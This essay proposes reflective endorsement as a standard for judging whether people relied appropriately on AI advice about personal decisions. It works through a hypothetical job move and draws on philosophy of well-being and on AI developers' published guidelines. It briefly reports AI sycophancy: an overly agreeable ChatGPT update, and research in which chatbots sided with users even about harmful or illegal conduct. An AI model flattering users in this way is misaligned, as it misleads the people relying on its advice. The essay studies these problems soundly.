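# Reflective endorsement as a standard for relying on AI personal advice

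## What the standard asks, and why personal advice needs one

Reflective endorsement is a proposed standard for judging whether someone was right to follow an AI system's advice. It concerns personal questions, such as whether to take a job, leave a partner or have an optional operation, which often have no correct answer to check the advice against. Under this standard, a person relied on the advice appropriately if they themselves would approve of their decision after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. Philosophers have long tied a person's good to what that person would want if fully informed. The idea is newer in writing about AI, where it competes with a method of assessing reliance that researchers developed for tasks with known correct answers.

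Ana is offered a job in another city but leans towards staying where she is. She describes the offer and her life to a chatbot, which recommends that she move, and she does. Her preference before hearing any advice is her *initial lean*. She would have stayed without the chatbot, so her move is an *advice-influenced decision*, one that would have been different, or differently made, without the advice. Whether she relied on the chatbot appropriately depends on what "appropriately" means, and the usual meaning does not fit her case very well.

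### Grading reliance with an answer key

Most research on AI advice starts from the rule that people should accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect recommendation is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a correct one is *under-reliance*. The rule suits experiments in which people try, say, to spot fake reviews, because the experimenter can check each response against a known answer.

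Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measure appropriate reliance and kept 22 of 729 results. Studies had to use an objective metric, so a study of people deciding whether to move to another city could have qualified only if someone had decided beforehand which participants ought to move. The topics reflect this requirement, with seven studies on education, seven on business and other work, and five on leisure, sport or the arts.

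Even when a question has a known right answer, people often fail to tell good advice from bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates 29 results on whether an AI's explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The explanations clearly helped in only five, and in all five they let the person check the answer. A highlighted path through a maze is an example, since anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. Ana's chatbot can explain at length why she should go, but nothing in its explanation lets her check that advice in the same way.

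Fok and Weld call the usual rule *outcome-graded reliance*, and they think it is a poor measure even where answers exist. An AI might predict that neither of two loan applicants who look identical on paper will default, and then one of them does. Under this rule, a loan officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, even though the officer had no way to tell the cases apart. They also ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky result.

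Their alternative is *strategy-graded reliance*. Let *p*(AI) be the probability that the AI's recommendation is correct, given what the person knows at the time, and *p*(own) the probability that the person's own answer is correct. The person should accept the recommendation when *p*(AI) is greater than *p*(own). Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and that decision is still right even if the AI turns out to be wrong. The person can estimate *p*(AI) from the AI's track record, the details of the case (experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to err) or the AI's known tendencies, such as rarely giving false positives.

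Strategy grading takes luck out of the verdict, and a standard for personal advice ought to do the same. But both of its probabilities are probabilities of being *correct*. For Ana to know that the chatbot is right about relocations four times out of five, somebody would have had to mark its earlier recommendations against a criterion for a good relocation, and there is no such answer key for those decisions, just as there is none for Ana's.

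Fok and Weld address a related problem using a distinction from the psychology of groups. *Intellective* tasks have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, while *judgmental* tasks call for evaluative, behavioural or aesthetic judgement and have no demonstrably correct answer. They class loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgmental. Yet a borrower eventually repays or defaults, so a researcher can score the loan decision against that outcome. Ana's choice can't be scored this way because she will live only one of the two lives. Even if she could inspect both, she would still have to decide how to weigh a better job against seeing her old friends twice a year.

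A group working on a judgmental task is usually considered successful if it reaches consensus. Ana is deciding alone, so the nearest equivalent would be whether she still agrees with her decision once she has thought about it properly. Reflective endorsement measures roughly this.

The checkable parts of personal advice still have to be correct. If the chatbot told Ana that rents in the new city are a third lower than they are, that advice was incorrect in the ordinary sense, and the older rule applies to it. The older rule also covers the dose of a medicine, but not the choice between two reasonable treatments. Reflective endorsement is for the questions that remain once the facts are right, and there are many of these in decisions about work, family and health.

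### The standard, and what it is not

A person relied appropriately on AI advice if, after informed reflection, they would endorse the decision they made in response to it, whether or not they followed the advice.

The last clause matters because under-reliance is also a failure. If Ana had stayed, but would on informed reflection think she should have gone, she set aside advice she should have followed. The word "would" matters because most people never sit down to review a decision this way. The standard therefore concerns a verdict they may never give, and any review a researcher arranges is only evidence of it. The verdict is also about the decision, not the chatbot. If Ana approved of the move but thought she had let a machine settle it too quickly, her reliance would still be appropriate under the wording above, which some people will find too lenient.

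One could also combine the standard with strategy grading by replacing correctness with endorsement. Ana should then follow the chatbot if she is more likely to endorse the decision it recommends than the one she would make by herself. This version is attractive because it can be used in advance, but it requires figures on how often people in her position endorse each choice, and nobody can collect those without first measuring endorsement.

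Several more familiar measures look like endorsement and are easier to collect. The easiest is satisfaction with the conversation. Ana may give the chat five stars that evening because it was warm and took her ambitions seriously, months before she has lived with any of the consequences. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admits that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what helped. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. Conversely, a chatbot that pressed Ana on awkward points might have annoyed her but still led her to a decision she endorses.

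Absence of regret is closer, but regret is a feeling about what one has lost, and people can feel it about decisions they would make again. Ana may miss her friends badly and wish the job had been in her own city without thinking she chose wrongly. A person who feels no regret may also not have thought about the decision since, whereas endorsement requires a judgement.

People can endorse a decision that turned out badly, so endorsement is different from a good outcome, which is perhaps the most tempting substitute for it. Suppose the firm collapses eight months after Ana arrives, and she comes home with less money than she left with. Looking back, she finds that she had asked sensible questions about the firm's finances, had savings to cover a failure, and had wanted for years to find out whether she could do harder work. She wishes the firm had survived, but she still thinks that going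 was the right decision for her.

Her verdict holds only if the collapse itself is not among the facts that inform her reflection. If "informed" included knowledge of the future, every unlucky decision would fail the test, and the standard would again amount to judging decisions by their outcomes.

Even when a question has a correct answer, people who rely on AI advice equally well can get different results. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Both accept its answer whenever it is right and otherwise classify the image themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery's overall accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both used the advice about as well as anyone could, but their results differ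 by 27 percentage points because Avery is better at classifying images alone.

Improved well-being can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose instead that the firm prospers. Ana likes her colleagues, sleeps better and would score higher on any questionnaire about her life than before the move. But she had promised her sister that she would share the care of their mother that year. She barely mentioned this to the chatbot, which mainly compared salary and prospects, and her sister managed alone. When Ana thinks it through, she concludes that she should have asked for a later start date or turned the job down. She is happy with how things went but does not endorse what she did. By the standard, she over-relied on the advice, and neither a satisfaction survey nor a well-being scale would detect this.

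### What AI developers have written

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, comes closer to stating this standard than OpenAI does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, says that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it.

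This standard applies to a pattern of use, such as leaning on the assistant for code or for comfort. Applying it to a single decision such as Ana's is a further step, which Askell and colleagues do not take in that passage. Nor do they specify there how long the reflection should last or what the person should know by the end of it. If Ana approves of the move in March and disapproves in October, the passage gives no way of choosing the *judging self*, the version of her whose verdict counts. They also include a second test, the person's interest, but give no rule for cases in which someone would endorse a dependence that is bad for them. Shortly afterwards they add that they want people to leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off", which is closer to satisfaction than to endorsement.

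The model also has to predict the verdict during the conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's own models can rely only on what they can observe in the current interaction and rarely know the user's full situation. Claude would be in much the same position with Ana, who might never mention her mother.

OpenAI's statements put more weight on who decides. Its August 2025 post describes ChatGPT's role in personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding", and gives the example of a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. OpenAI says ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons instead of giving her an answer, and it promised new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions "soon". The post gives no criterion for whether the user decided well. It treats frequent return visits as a sign of usefulness, although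 people also return out of habit. Its closing test is whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support, which relies on the judgment of a concerned third party and not on the user's.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has similar language. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, sets the aim of helping users to "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), uses the phrase "their own informed decisions" in a passage on limiting the impact of a model's errors, where giving users the information they need is one safeguard among several. The meaning of these sentences depends heavily on "best" and "informed", which neither sentence explains. In March 2026, OpenAI also wrote that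 models often work where there is no one morally correct answer, and that it intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. Reflective endorsement would be one way to spell out "user benefit", but OpenAI does not adopt it there. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts their safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals.

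Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a proposal from outside the companies, offers draft wording for documents of this kind. Its author describes it as a couple of days' work with very tentative conclusions. Under the proposal, an AI deciding whether to challenge the way a user has framed a question should ask itself whether the user would thank it for doing so, "either now or in hindsight". Such details matter a great deal because the user's judgment now may well differ from their judgment in hindsight. For example, a challenge might irritate Ana tonight, but she may be grateful for it next year.

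Forethought and OpenAI also disagree about whether an AI should give a recommendation at all. Under Forethought's draft, an AI should give one if the user asks and it has enough context, while OpenAI's treatment of the break-up question would have it hold back. Reflective endorsement does not settle that disagreement in advance. A chatbot that only asked Ana questions could still have moved her from staying to going through its choice of questions, and her decision would have needed testing just as much.

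## What counts as informed reflection

Whether Ana would approve of her move after informed reflection depends on what she knows when she reflects, how carefully she reflects, and which version of her is judging. Philosophers have dealt with these points in several ways, mostly while developing *full-information accounts*, theories on which what is good for a person depends on what they would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. Loeb (1995) calls these theories "enormously popular". Philosophers proposed them to explain what a person's good consists in, not to assess advice, so an evaluator who uses them must adapt them.

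The differences between them are easiest to see in a version of Ana's case that combines the firm's collapse, which no applicant could have foreseen, with the neglected promise to her sister. Ana also leaned towards staying at first partly because she dreaded living among strangers, a fear that went back to one miserable year at boarding school.

### Foreseeing the consequences

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, rejects the idea that a person's good is whatever they happen to desire. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the after-effects without feeling them in advance. For Sidgwick, a person's good on the whole is what they would now desire and seek if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", accurately foreseeing all the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realising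 them in imagination.

Sidgwick says "now" deliberately, because he wants a choice judged by the person at the time of choosing, with foresight added. He decides that never coming to regret a choice is not enough, because some conduct changes what people want. A man may live until death as "a contented pig" when he might have been something better. If Ana had stayed, let her ambitions lapse and felt perfectly happy about it, her happiness would not prove that staying was good for her.

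With that foresight, Ana would see the collapse, her sister's exhausting year, and whatever she gained from eight months of harder work. She would probably have stayed. On Sidgwick's definition, the advice led her away from her good, though neither she nor the chatbot could have known it.

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, builds on Sidgwick's definition but allows for ignorance. The *objectively rational* plan is the one a person would choose with complete and accurate information. A plan is *subjectively rational* if the person has done as well as a rational person can with the information available. Moving may have been subjectively rational for Ana even if it was objectively a mistake, and Rawls thinks she would then have no cause to reproach herself. Subjective rationality is the better model for judging reliance, since the standard already ignores the collapse. But Rawls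 does not excuse hasty inferences or confusion about what one really wanted. Ana knew about her promise, and if she would have given it more weight had she slowed down, the move was not subjectively rational either.

Rawls also says that people should deliberate until the likely benefits of a better plan no longer outweigh the time and effort of finding it, and that it is often perfectly rational to settle for a satisfactory plan. Someone who dislikes deliberating may skip it if they accept the consequences. They are irrational only if their unwillingness to think leads them into trouble that they would admit, on reflection, they should have avoided by thinking. That describes Ana quite well if she never considered asking for a later start date. Like Sidgwick, Rawls denies that a lack of regret is sufficient, because there may be a much better plan the person has not considered.

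Rawls's advice on examining desires bears on Ana's dread of strangers. People often form aversions when they are young and lack the experience to correct them, and knowing where an aversion came from can help someone see how much it matters to them. Rawls does not reject a desire just because it has an unhappy origin, since it may still fit well into the person's plans. Unlike Sidgwick's definition, his account also considers how later selves would judge the plan. At each time, a person should be able to affirm the plan they have been following, so that the self at one time has no complaint against the self at another. By October, Ana might well have a complaint about how little thought she gave her sister in March.

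### Exposure, advice and identity

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process, a person repeatedly brings to mind the information relevant to the desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The process is supposed to rely only on facts and logic, without anyone supplying values.

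Ana could spend several evenings picturing ordinary life in the new city, including the neighbours, the colleagues and the first few dull weekends. Her dread might then fade, which would leave her with less reason to stay. But picturing broken nights and hospital waiting rooms vividly enough could also weaken her wish to look after her mother, even though that wish was never mistaken.

Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's reply to worries of this kind. Brandt says a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it", and not because one can imagine some process that would. Piper objects that this is no distinction, because a claim about what exposure *would* do is still about a hypothetical process. An evaluator could answer her by running the exposure, but that would not help with Ana's mother,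 because Brandt's test would count the wish as irrational if it did fade.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, distinguishes the person who is informed from the person who has to live with the decision. He pairs an actual person, A, with A+, an idealized version of A who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's constitution, circumstances and history. A+ says what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, because his needs are different from A's. For instance, A+ has no use for further information, but he may well want A to seek some.

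Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which is hard to detect by introspection, and that milk would make him worse. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie will find clear liquids, and he still wants Lonnie to want them. Ana-Plus would know how to handle the new manager and whom to befriend at work, so the job might suit her very well. But she has to advise an Ana who knows none of this and who will feel guilty every Sunday when her sister rings. She might want Ana to ask for a later start date, or to turn down a job that Ana-Plus herself would enjoy.

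Since Ana-Plus has full factual knowledge, she probably also foresees the collapse. The promise matters to her only to the extent that keeping it is part of what she would want for Ana. Railton is describing a person's non-moral good, and he accepts that someone may have an interest in things that others find wrong.

The phrase "reflective endorsement" is most associated with Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where it has less to do with information. Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Whether they can endorse it depends on their practical identity, meaning the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or parent. Ana could know every fact about rents and salaries and still find that she couldn't think of herself as a good sister if she left her sister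 to cope alone.

These accounts therefore judge Ana's reliance differently. The collapse counts against the move for Sidgwick and probably for Railton. It is irrelevant to whether her plan was subjectively rational in Rawls's sense, and to Korsgaard's question. The answers to both depend mainly on the promise. Brandt's test could go either way, depending on which of her desires wear off first.

### An economic version

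Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, give a version designed for algorithms that help people decide. Let X stand for a person's preferences and circumstances, and D(X) for the choice they actually make. D\*(X) is the choice they would make if they had all the information feasibly accessible at the time, fully understood the context and had thought it through carefully. The person's error is the difference:

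ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Ludwig and colleagues use the error term to sort existing approaches. People who would leave everyone alone assume that ε(X) is zero or close to it. People who "nudge", for instance by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, assume that all or most people err in the same direction. Designers of traditional recommender systems assume that the errors average out to zero after accounting for the features of the person and the choice. None of these assumptions suits personal advice, because some people take too many career risks and others take too few.

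In this notation, if moving is 1 and staying is 0, Ana's initial lean was 0 and her decision was 1. If D\*(X) is 1, the chatbot's advice changed her error from −1 to 0, and she relied on it appropriately. If D\*(X) is 0, the advice changed her error from 0 to 1, which is over-reliance. Had she ignored the advice when D\*(X) was 1, her error would have stayed at −1, which is under-reliance.

Ludwig and colleagues call D\*(X) "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from Rawls's work on moral judgment and extend to everyday choices. They explicitly distinguish it from omniscience. Later events do not undermine a decision, and neither do later changes in the person's preferences. The collapse therefore does not count against the earlier decision, and neither would learning a year later that Ana had come to love big cities.

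They also do not require anyone to reflect. The choice only has to approximate the person's most considered judgment, and an algorithm could do much of the thinking, though the person would lose some of the benefits of agency. Taken literally, this means Ana could follow the chatbot without thinking and still have relied on it appropriately, as long as careful thought would have led her to the same choice. The standard's own wording is equally lenient.

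Ludwig and colleagues themselves give a reason to be uneasy about it. If an employer enrols someone in a savings plan without their noticing, they have less money at the end of each month and may borrow to make up the difference. The saving only makes sense if they have thought about where the money will come from. Similarly, if Ana moved without understanding why the move suited her, she might sign a three-year lease in a city she meant to try for one year.

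Informed reflection also requires careful thought, which is separate from having the facts. In a study that Ludwig and colleagues describe, students imagined running an airline that had almost finished developing a plane when a rival brought out a better and cheaper one. When the researchers mentioned the money already spent, 85% of the students chose to pay for the last 10% of the work, but most chose not to when it was left out. The information was true, but it made the choice worse. Ana might similarly stay in her flat because of the years she has spent doing it up, and telling her more about the flat would not help.

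A weakness of the definition is that it equates the choice a careful person would make with the choice that has the highest utility. That works if Ana's preferences already rank her options and she only has to discover the ranking. Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether someone has reached D\*(X) by seeing if the choice stays the same under new information and framings. But a choice might keep changing because there is no ranking to find.

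### Objections to the informed self

Full-information accounts have drawn heavy criticism since the late 1980s, much of it about whether the informed self is possible. According to Norlin (1995), reviewing one of the critics, the accounts describe a person who fully comprehends, intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the various ways her life might go. To judge the move, Ana would have to know what it is like to be the woman who left and the woman who stayed. After ten years, those two women might have different tastes, friends and ideas of a good evening.

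*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995), the paper Norlin was reviewing, begins with the difficulty of comparing lives in which we would become different persons. Rosati writes that people often think they could evaluate their options effectively if they had enough information about all of them at once. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable". In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel argues that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental part in shaping how people can value things at all. Ana might enjoy the new city largely because she doesn't know it yet. A judge who already remembered every street could not share that enjoyment and might not weigh it properly.

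Even a fixed list of facts can be presented in different ways. Brandt defines which information is "available" and which is "relevant", as Velleman (1988) sets out. But Ana may react differently to a table of the hours her sister spends on care than to her sister's voice on the phone at eleven at night, even though both are accurate. The phrase "as vividly as possible" seems to favour the phone call, but it is not obvious why the more vivid presentation should be fairer.

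Railton offers a partial reply. People do seem to have fairly definite answers about how their desires would change if a few of their beliefs changed. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A very large change in belief might be a long series of small ones, so perhaps there are also definite answers about what A+ would want. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which Railton concedes is "a big 'if'". What Ana ends up wanting may well depend on whether she hears about the job or about her mother first.

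The reply is more useful to an evaluator than to a philosopher. Someone assessing Ana's reliance needs to know whether she would still approve of the decision after learning a limited number of things that she could have found out. The small changes are enough to test this, without a judge who has lived both lives. However, her approval then shows only that the facts on the list don't undermine the decision, not that the move was good for her.

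Even if a fully informed Ana were possible, it is unclear why the actual Ana should defer to her. Murphy compares this problem with a familiar complaint about Rawls's theory of justice, that an agreement between imaginary people does not bind real ones. Rosati's objection, as Beaulieu summarises it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is more specific. Full-information accounts identify a person with her current system of motives, so they cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's ideals may conflict with those motives. If Ana is timid and wishes she weren't, an adviser who only works out what timid Ana would want, given more facts, overlooks that wish. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motivational system, so the informed self would take them into account.

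Railton defends the informed self's authority by appealing to ordinary experience. When people doubt whether something they want is good for them, it is usually because they suspect that they know too little or have not thought properly. Presumably, the doubt would shrink if they learned that they would still want it with full information, and grow if they learned that they would not. Railton admits that this may be a fact about psychology and not a demand of reason. It still fairly describes why Ana might care what she would think if she knew more, and it is most convincing when the better-informed self is close to the actual one. Ana has much more reason to listen to the Ana of next Thursday, who has read the firm's accounts and spoken to her sister, than to a being who remembers every life she could have led.

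But even that much information may change what Ana thinks as well as reveal it, and just asking her to reflect will probably change her mind slightly. Railton warns that giving people the knowledge needed to measure their interests may alter the psychology being measured, and that merely reflecting on a preference tends to affect the preference a person expresses. He compares this to interference in a physical measurement and says it calls for caution, though not for scepticism.

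David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different problem. In ordinary inquiry, we prefer judgments made under good conditions because they are more likely to be true. *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sobel's work, explains that most defenders of full-information accounts cannot give this reason, because they believe the informed person's response makes something good rather than tracking an independent fact about what is good. It is then unclear why that response should count for more than the one the person already has, and critics suspect that defenders require good conditions only to avoid embarrassing results.

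Sobel, who had himself criticised full-information accounts, replied to this objection in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). He argues, roughly, that information directs a person's attitude at the real option. If Ana wants a job because she imagines free weekends, but it involves working most Saturdays, then the job she wants is different from the one on offer. By correcting her mistake, we learn what she thinks of the actual job, without relying on any independent fact about her good. Some philosophers, including Eden Lin according to *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), would drop idealisation from accounts of welfare altogether.

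Sobel's reply seems right, though it supports some kinds of idealisation much better than others. It explains why Ana should know about the Saturdays, but does less to explain why she should have unlimited powers of imagination, or why a desire that fades after the twentieth vivid rehearsal should count for less than one that doesn't.

### Decisions with no single verdict

Informed reflection may also fail to produce one answer for reasons unrelated to the limits of the person reflecting. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the value of pursuing truth. The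 difference between these values is too important for the person to be indifferent. A small improvement to one option would break a tie but need not break parity. If Ana finds that another £500 a year would leave her just as torn between the job and her old life, the options were not equally good to begin with.

In Chang's view, a person facing such a choice can *drift*, choosing an option without endorsing it, or *commit*, endorsing some feature of an option and so creating a new reason to choose it. Villiger thinks AI can do little more for a drifter than replace a coin toss, but that it can help someone commit, either by prompting thoughts that lead to a reason of their own or by producing text containing a reason they recognise and adopt. For example, the would-be physician might realise during the conversation that she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being.

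Villiger argues that a person can make a reason her own even if she found it in a chatbot's words. But he thinks it would be wrong simply to commit to whatever the chatbot recommends, because that commitment would not rest on her own reasons. The distinction is sensible, but an outsider would struggle to apply it. If Ana says she moved "to find out what I'm capable of", and the chatbot used nearly the same phrase, an outsider can't tell from her statement whether she made the reason her own or deferred to the chatbot.

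Parity also limits how much a later endorsement can show. Committing to an option adds value to it, so Ana may sincerely approve of her move partly because she committed to it, and she might have approved of staying for the same reason. Behaviour doesn't reveal whether a preference came from commitment or was there all along. In Villiger's example, someone for whom tennis and football are on a par commits to tennis and chooses it again next time, just as they would if they had always preferred it. He suggests that designers could program an AI system to flag possible parity when the values at stake differ in kind, when neither dominates, and when the data fit several explanations of the person's preferences equally well.

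Not every hard choice involves parity. Villiger mentions other explanations, including ignorance of something relevant. In that case, there is a correct ranking, and more information should help reveal it. If Ana's options are on a par, however, she could collect facts forever without finding such a ranking.

A person facing a *transformative* choice lacks knowledge that they cannot get in advance. L. A. Paul's standard case is having a first child. Paul argues that a person can learn what being a parent is like for them only by becoming one, so beforehand they do not know how much they would value it. Parenthood may also change what they value, so that someone who loved going out comes to prefer evenings at home. Ana's move is probably a mild case at most, since she has lived in cities and held jobs before. If she asked the chatbot whether to have a child, neither she nor an evaluator could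 know beforehand how much she would value being a parent, and her values afterwards might differ from those she had when she decided.

Villiger doubts that asking people who have already made the choice solves the problem, even though an AI system could draw on far more of them than Ana could meet. Numbers for utility have no natural zero or unit, so knowing that parenthood scored 40 for somebody else is like reading 40 on a thermometer with an unknown scale. Converting that score to Ana's scale would require at least two points where the two scales are known to line up, and there seem to be none. Ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect, but the steps between them may be uneven and people may understand the words differently.

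Villiger also considers a system that would predict a person's preferences from their emails and posts, which bioethicists have proposed for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Ana's data might show that she often watches videos of babies, but predicting her preferences from this requires a generalisation. One based on people like her would give a prediction about parenthood, but it would reflect their values. A generalisation from her own past choices would reflect her values, but not her values about parenthood, because she has never been a parent. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much weight she should give her present preferences against those she would acquire as a parent, since that is not a factual question.

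Villiger's overall conclusion is that if the values of a person's options do not settle the rational choice without AI, adding AI will not settle it. He assumes an unbiased AI that draws correct conclusions from its data, so real chatbots are no more likely to settle it. But he is asking whether a choice can maximise expected value. An evaluator using the more modest standard of Ludwig and colleagues could still ask whether Ana learned what she feasibly could, including what other parents say, and thought about it carefully. She can meet that standard without knowing what her own child would mean to her.

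Later endorsement is harder to use as a standard when a choice changes the preferences used to judge it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. They will later disapprove of whatever they do, so their later preferences provide no stable standard. The opposite pattern makes advice even harder to judge. If Ana would be glad to have had a child, and equally glad not to have had one, a chatbot could recommend either and receive her sincere endorsement years later.

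### What an evaluator has to specify

An evaluator has to decide which facts to give Ana before asking for her verdict. The best starting point is the information she could feasibly have obtained before accepting the job. That includes the firm's published accounts, the working hours, the rents, and her sister's view of what a year of caring alone would involve. It excludes the collapse. The evaluator should also tell her about any serious alternative she overlooked, such as the later start date. Otherwise she may approve of her decision only because she has nothing to compare it with. "Feasibly" also needs a limit, since Ana could in principle have hired an accountant to investigate her new employer. Under Rawls's rule, she should have looked further only if the likely benefit was worth the trouble.

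The same rule can determine how much reflection a decision needs. An evening may be enough for Ana to consider a job she can leave after six months, while an irreversible operation might call for several weeks and a conversation with someone who has had it. The evaluator should fix the amount beforehand, because otherwise Ana could stop as soon as she reaches the answer she was hoping for.

The evaluator also has to choose which version of Ana should judge. For most decisions, the sensible default is Ana as she was in March, with the values she had then but better information. This keeps later luck out of the verdict and prevents her from approving of the move merely because she has got used to it. However, only the later Ana can be asked, and she has to imagine not knowing what she now knows. When a decision changes the person judging it, as having a child may, choosing between the earlier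 and later self is a value judgment. The evaluator should state which self they chose and whether the other would disagree.

The permitted answers should include "either". If Ana would have endorsed staying as readily as moving, marking her move as correct credits the chatbot with finding the right answer when no single answer was right.

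## What to record and how to score it

After deciding what Ana should know, how long she should reflect and which version of her should judge, an evaluator still has to collect her answers and combine them with many other people's into a score. Much of this work comes before anyone has heard any advice, starting with a check that the standard suits the decision.

### Whether the standard applies

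Under reflective endorsement, the person who made a decision also judges it. That is reasonable when they are the one most affected by it. If Ana had asked whether to move her mother into a care home against her mother's wishes, Ana's approval a year later would tell us very little about whether the advice was good. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports research in the journal *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked about personal matters, even when they described harmful or illegal behaviour. If a chatbot reassures a man about how he treats his flatmate, he may go on endorsing his behaviour for years. Judging his decision requires an ethical or legal standard, and probably the flatmate's account as well.

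Ana's move is a borderline case for this standard. The standard still applies because the choice of job and city mostly affects her own life, but her endorsement would not show that she treated her sister fairly.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when relatives decide for a patient. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* lists 13 studies that gave relatives a regret questionnaire validated only with patients. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* tests a newer version for relatives. This version may measure the relative's regret well, but it can't show what the patient would have thought.

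Some people cannot be asked later what they think of a decision they made. Someone who refuses life-prolonging treatment may die as a result, and someone who makes plans early in dementia may be unable to review them later. The evaluator can ask for an informed verdict before the person acts, and should then report that no later check was possible. Long studies also lose a few participants this way. *Does a decision aid for prostate cancer affect different aspects*, by van Tol-Geerdink, Leer and colleagues, describes a Dutch trial that followed men with prostate cancer for a year after treatment. Two of the men died and one left with dementia.

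That trial also excluded patients whom a physician judged to have mental or cognitive problems. Similar exclusions in an evaluation of AI advice may leave out the people whom bad advice harms most, although a lean that someone records while drunk, manic or in the first days of grief is a poor guide to what they favour. If the impairment is temporary, the person can judge the advice after recovering. If it is lasting, somebody else has to assess whether the advice serves the person's interests. Either way, the evaluator should publish how many people the score leaves out.

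The decision also has to be a single one. According to PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research measures, a regret questionnaire is a poor fit for an ongoing process such as a treatment plan. A woman who spends a year asking a chatbot how to get on with her husband has made dozens of small choices, so it is unclear which one "do you endorse it?" refers to. If she moves out in May, the question can be about that decision.

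### What to record before the verdict

The first entry is the initial lean. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explain why it is indispensable. They define a person's reliance level, γ, as the probability that the person's action *a* matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*(AI) | *y*(AI) ≠ *y*(own)]

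If Ana had already leaned towards moving and the chatbot had agreed, her move would not show whether she relied on its advice. Guo and colleagues therefore leave such cases out of the reliance level. An evaluator should record them separately, because agreement can still strengthen an inclination that Ana would otherwise have questioned.

Laboratory researchers usually record a first answer. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies out of 22 in which people decide, see the advice and may then revise their decision. People at home rarely write down what they favour before opening a chatbot, so the evaluator has to ask. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Evaluation Measures* lists tools for measuring "predisposition" towards an option, but it is usually enough to ask, "Which option do you favour at the moment, if any?"

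The next thing to record is confidence, because someone who is 55% sure of staying is in a very different position from someone who is 95% sure when a chatbot tells them to go. A number from 0 to 100 is enough for most purposes. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) describes the Decisional Conflict Scale, which gives a fuller measure of how uncertain people feel about a choice. The standard research version has 16 statements with five possible answers each, and a simpler one has 10 questions with three.

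The person should then give their reasons in a few sentences of their own, which partly solves a problem from Villiger's discussion of commitment. If Ana wrote "I want to find out what I'm capable of" before the conversation, the chatbot did not supply that reason. If the phrase first appears in the chatbot's third message, the evaluator at least knows where it came from.

Asking people which way they lean may make them stick to that choice. An evaluator can check by omitting the questions for a small, randomly chosen group and seeing whether a larger share of that group than of the people who were asked does what the chatbot recommends.

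The record of the advice should include the whole conversation and the exact model. Somebody who doesn't know what Ana decided should classify what the chatbot recommended, with "nothing" as one of the options. Somebody who knows her decision could too easily read a balanced conversation as a push towards it.

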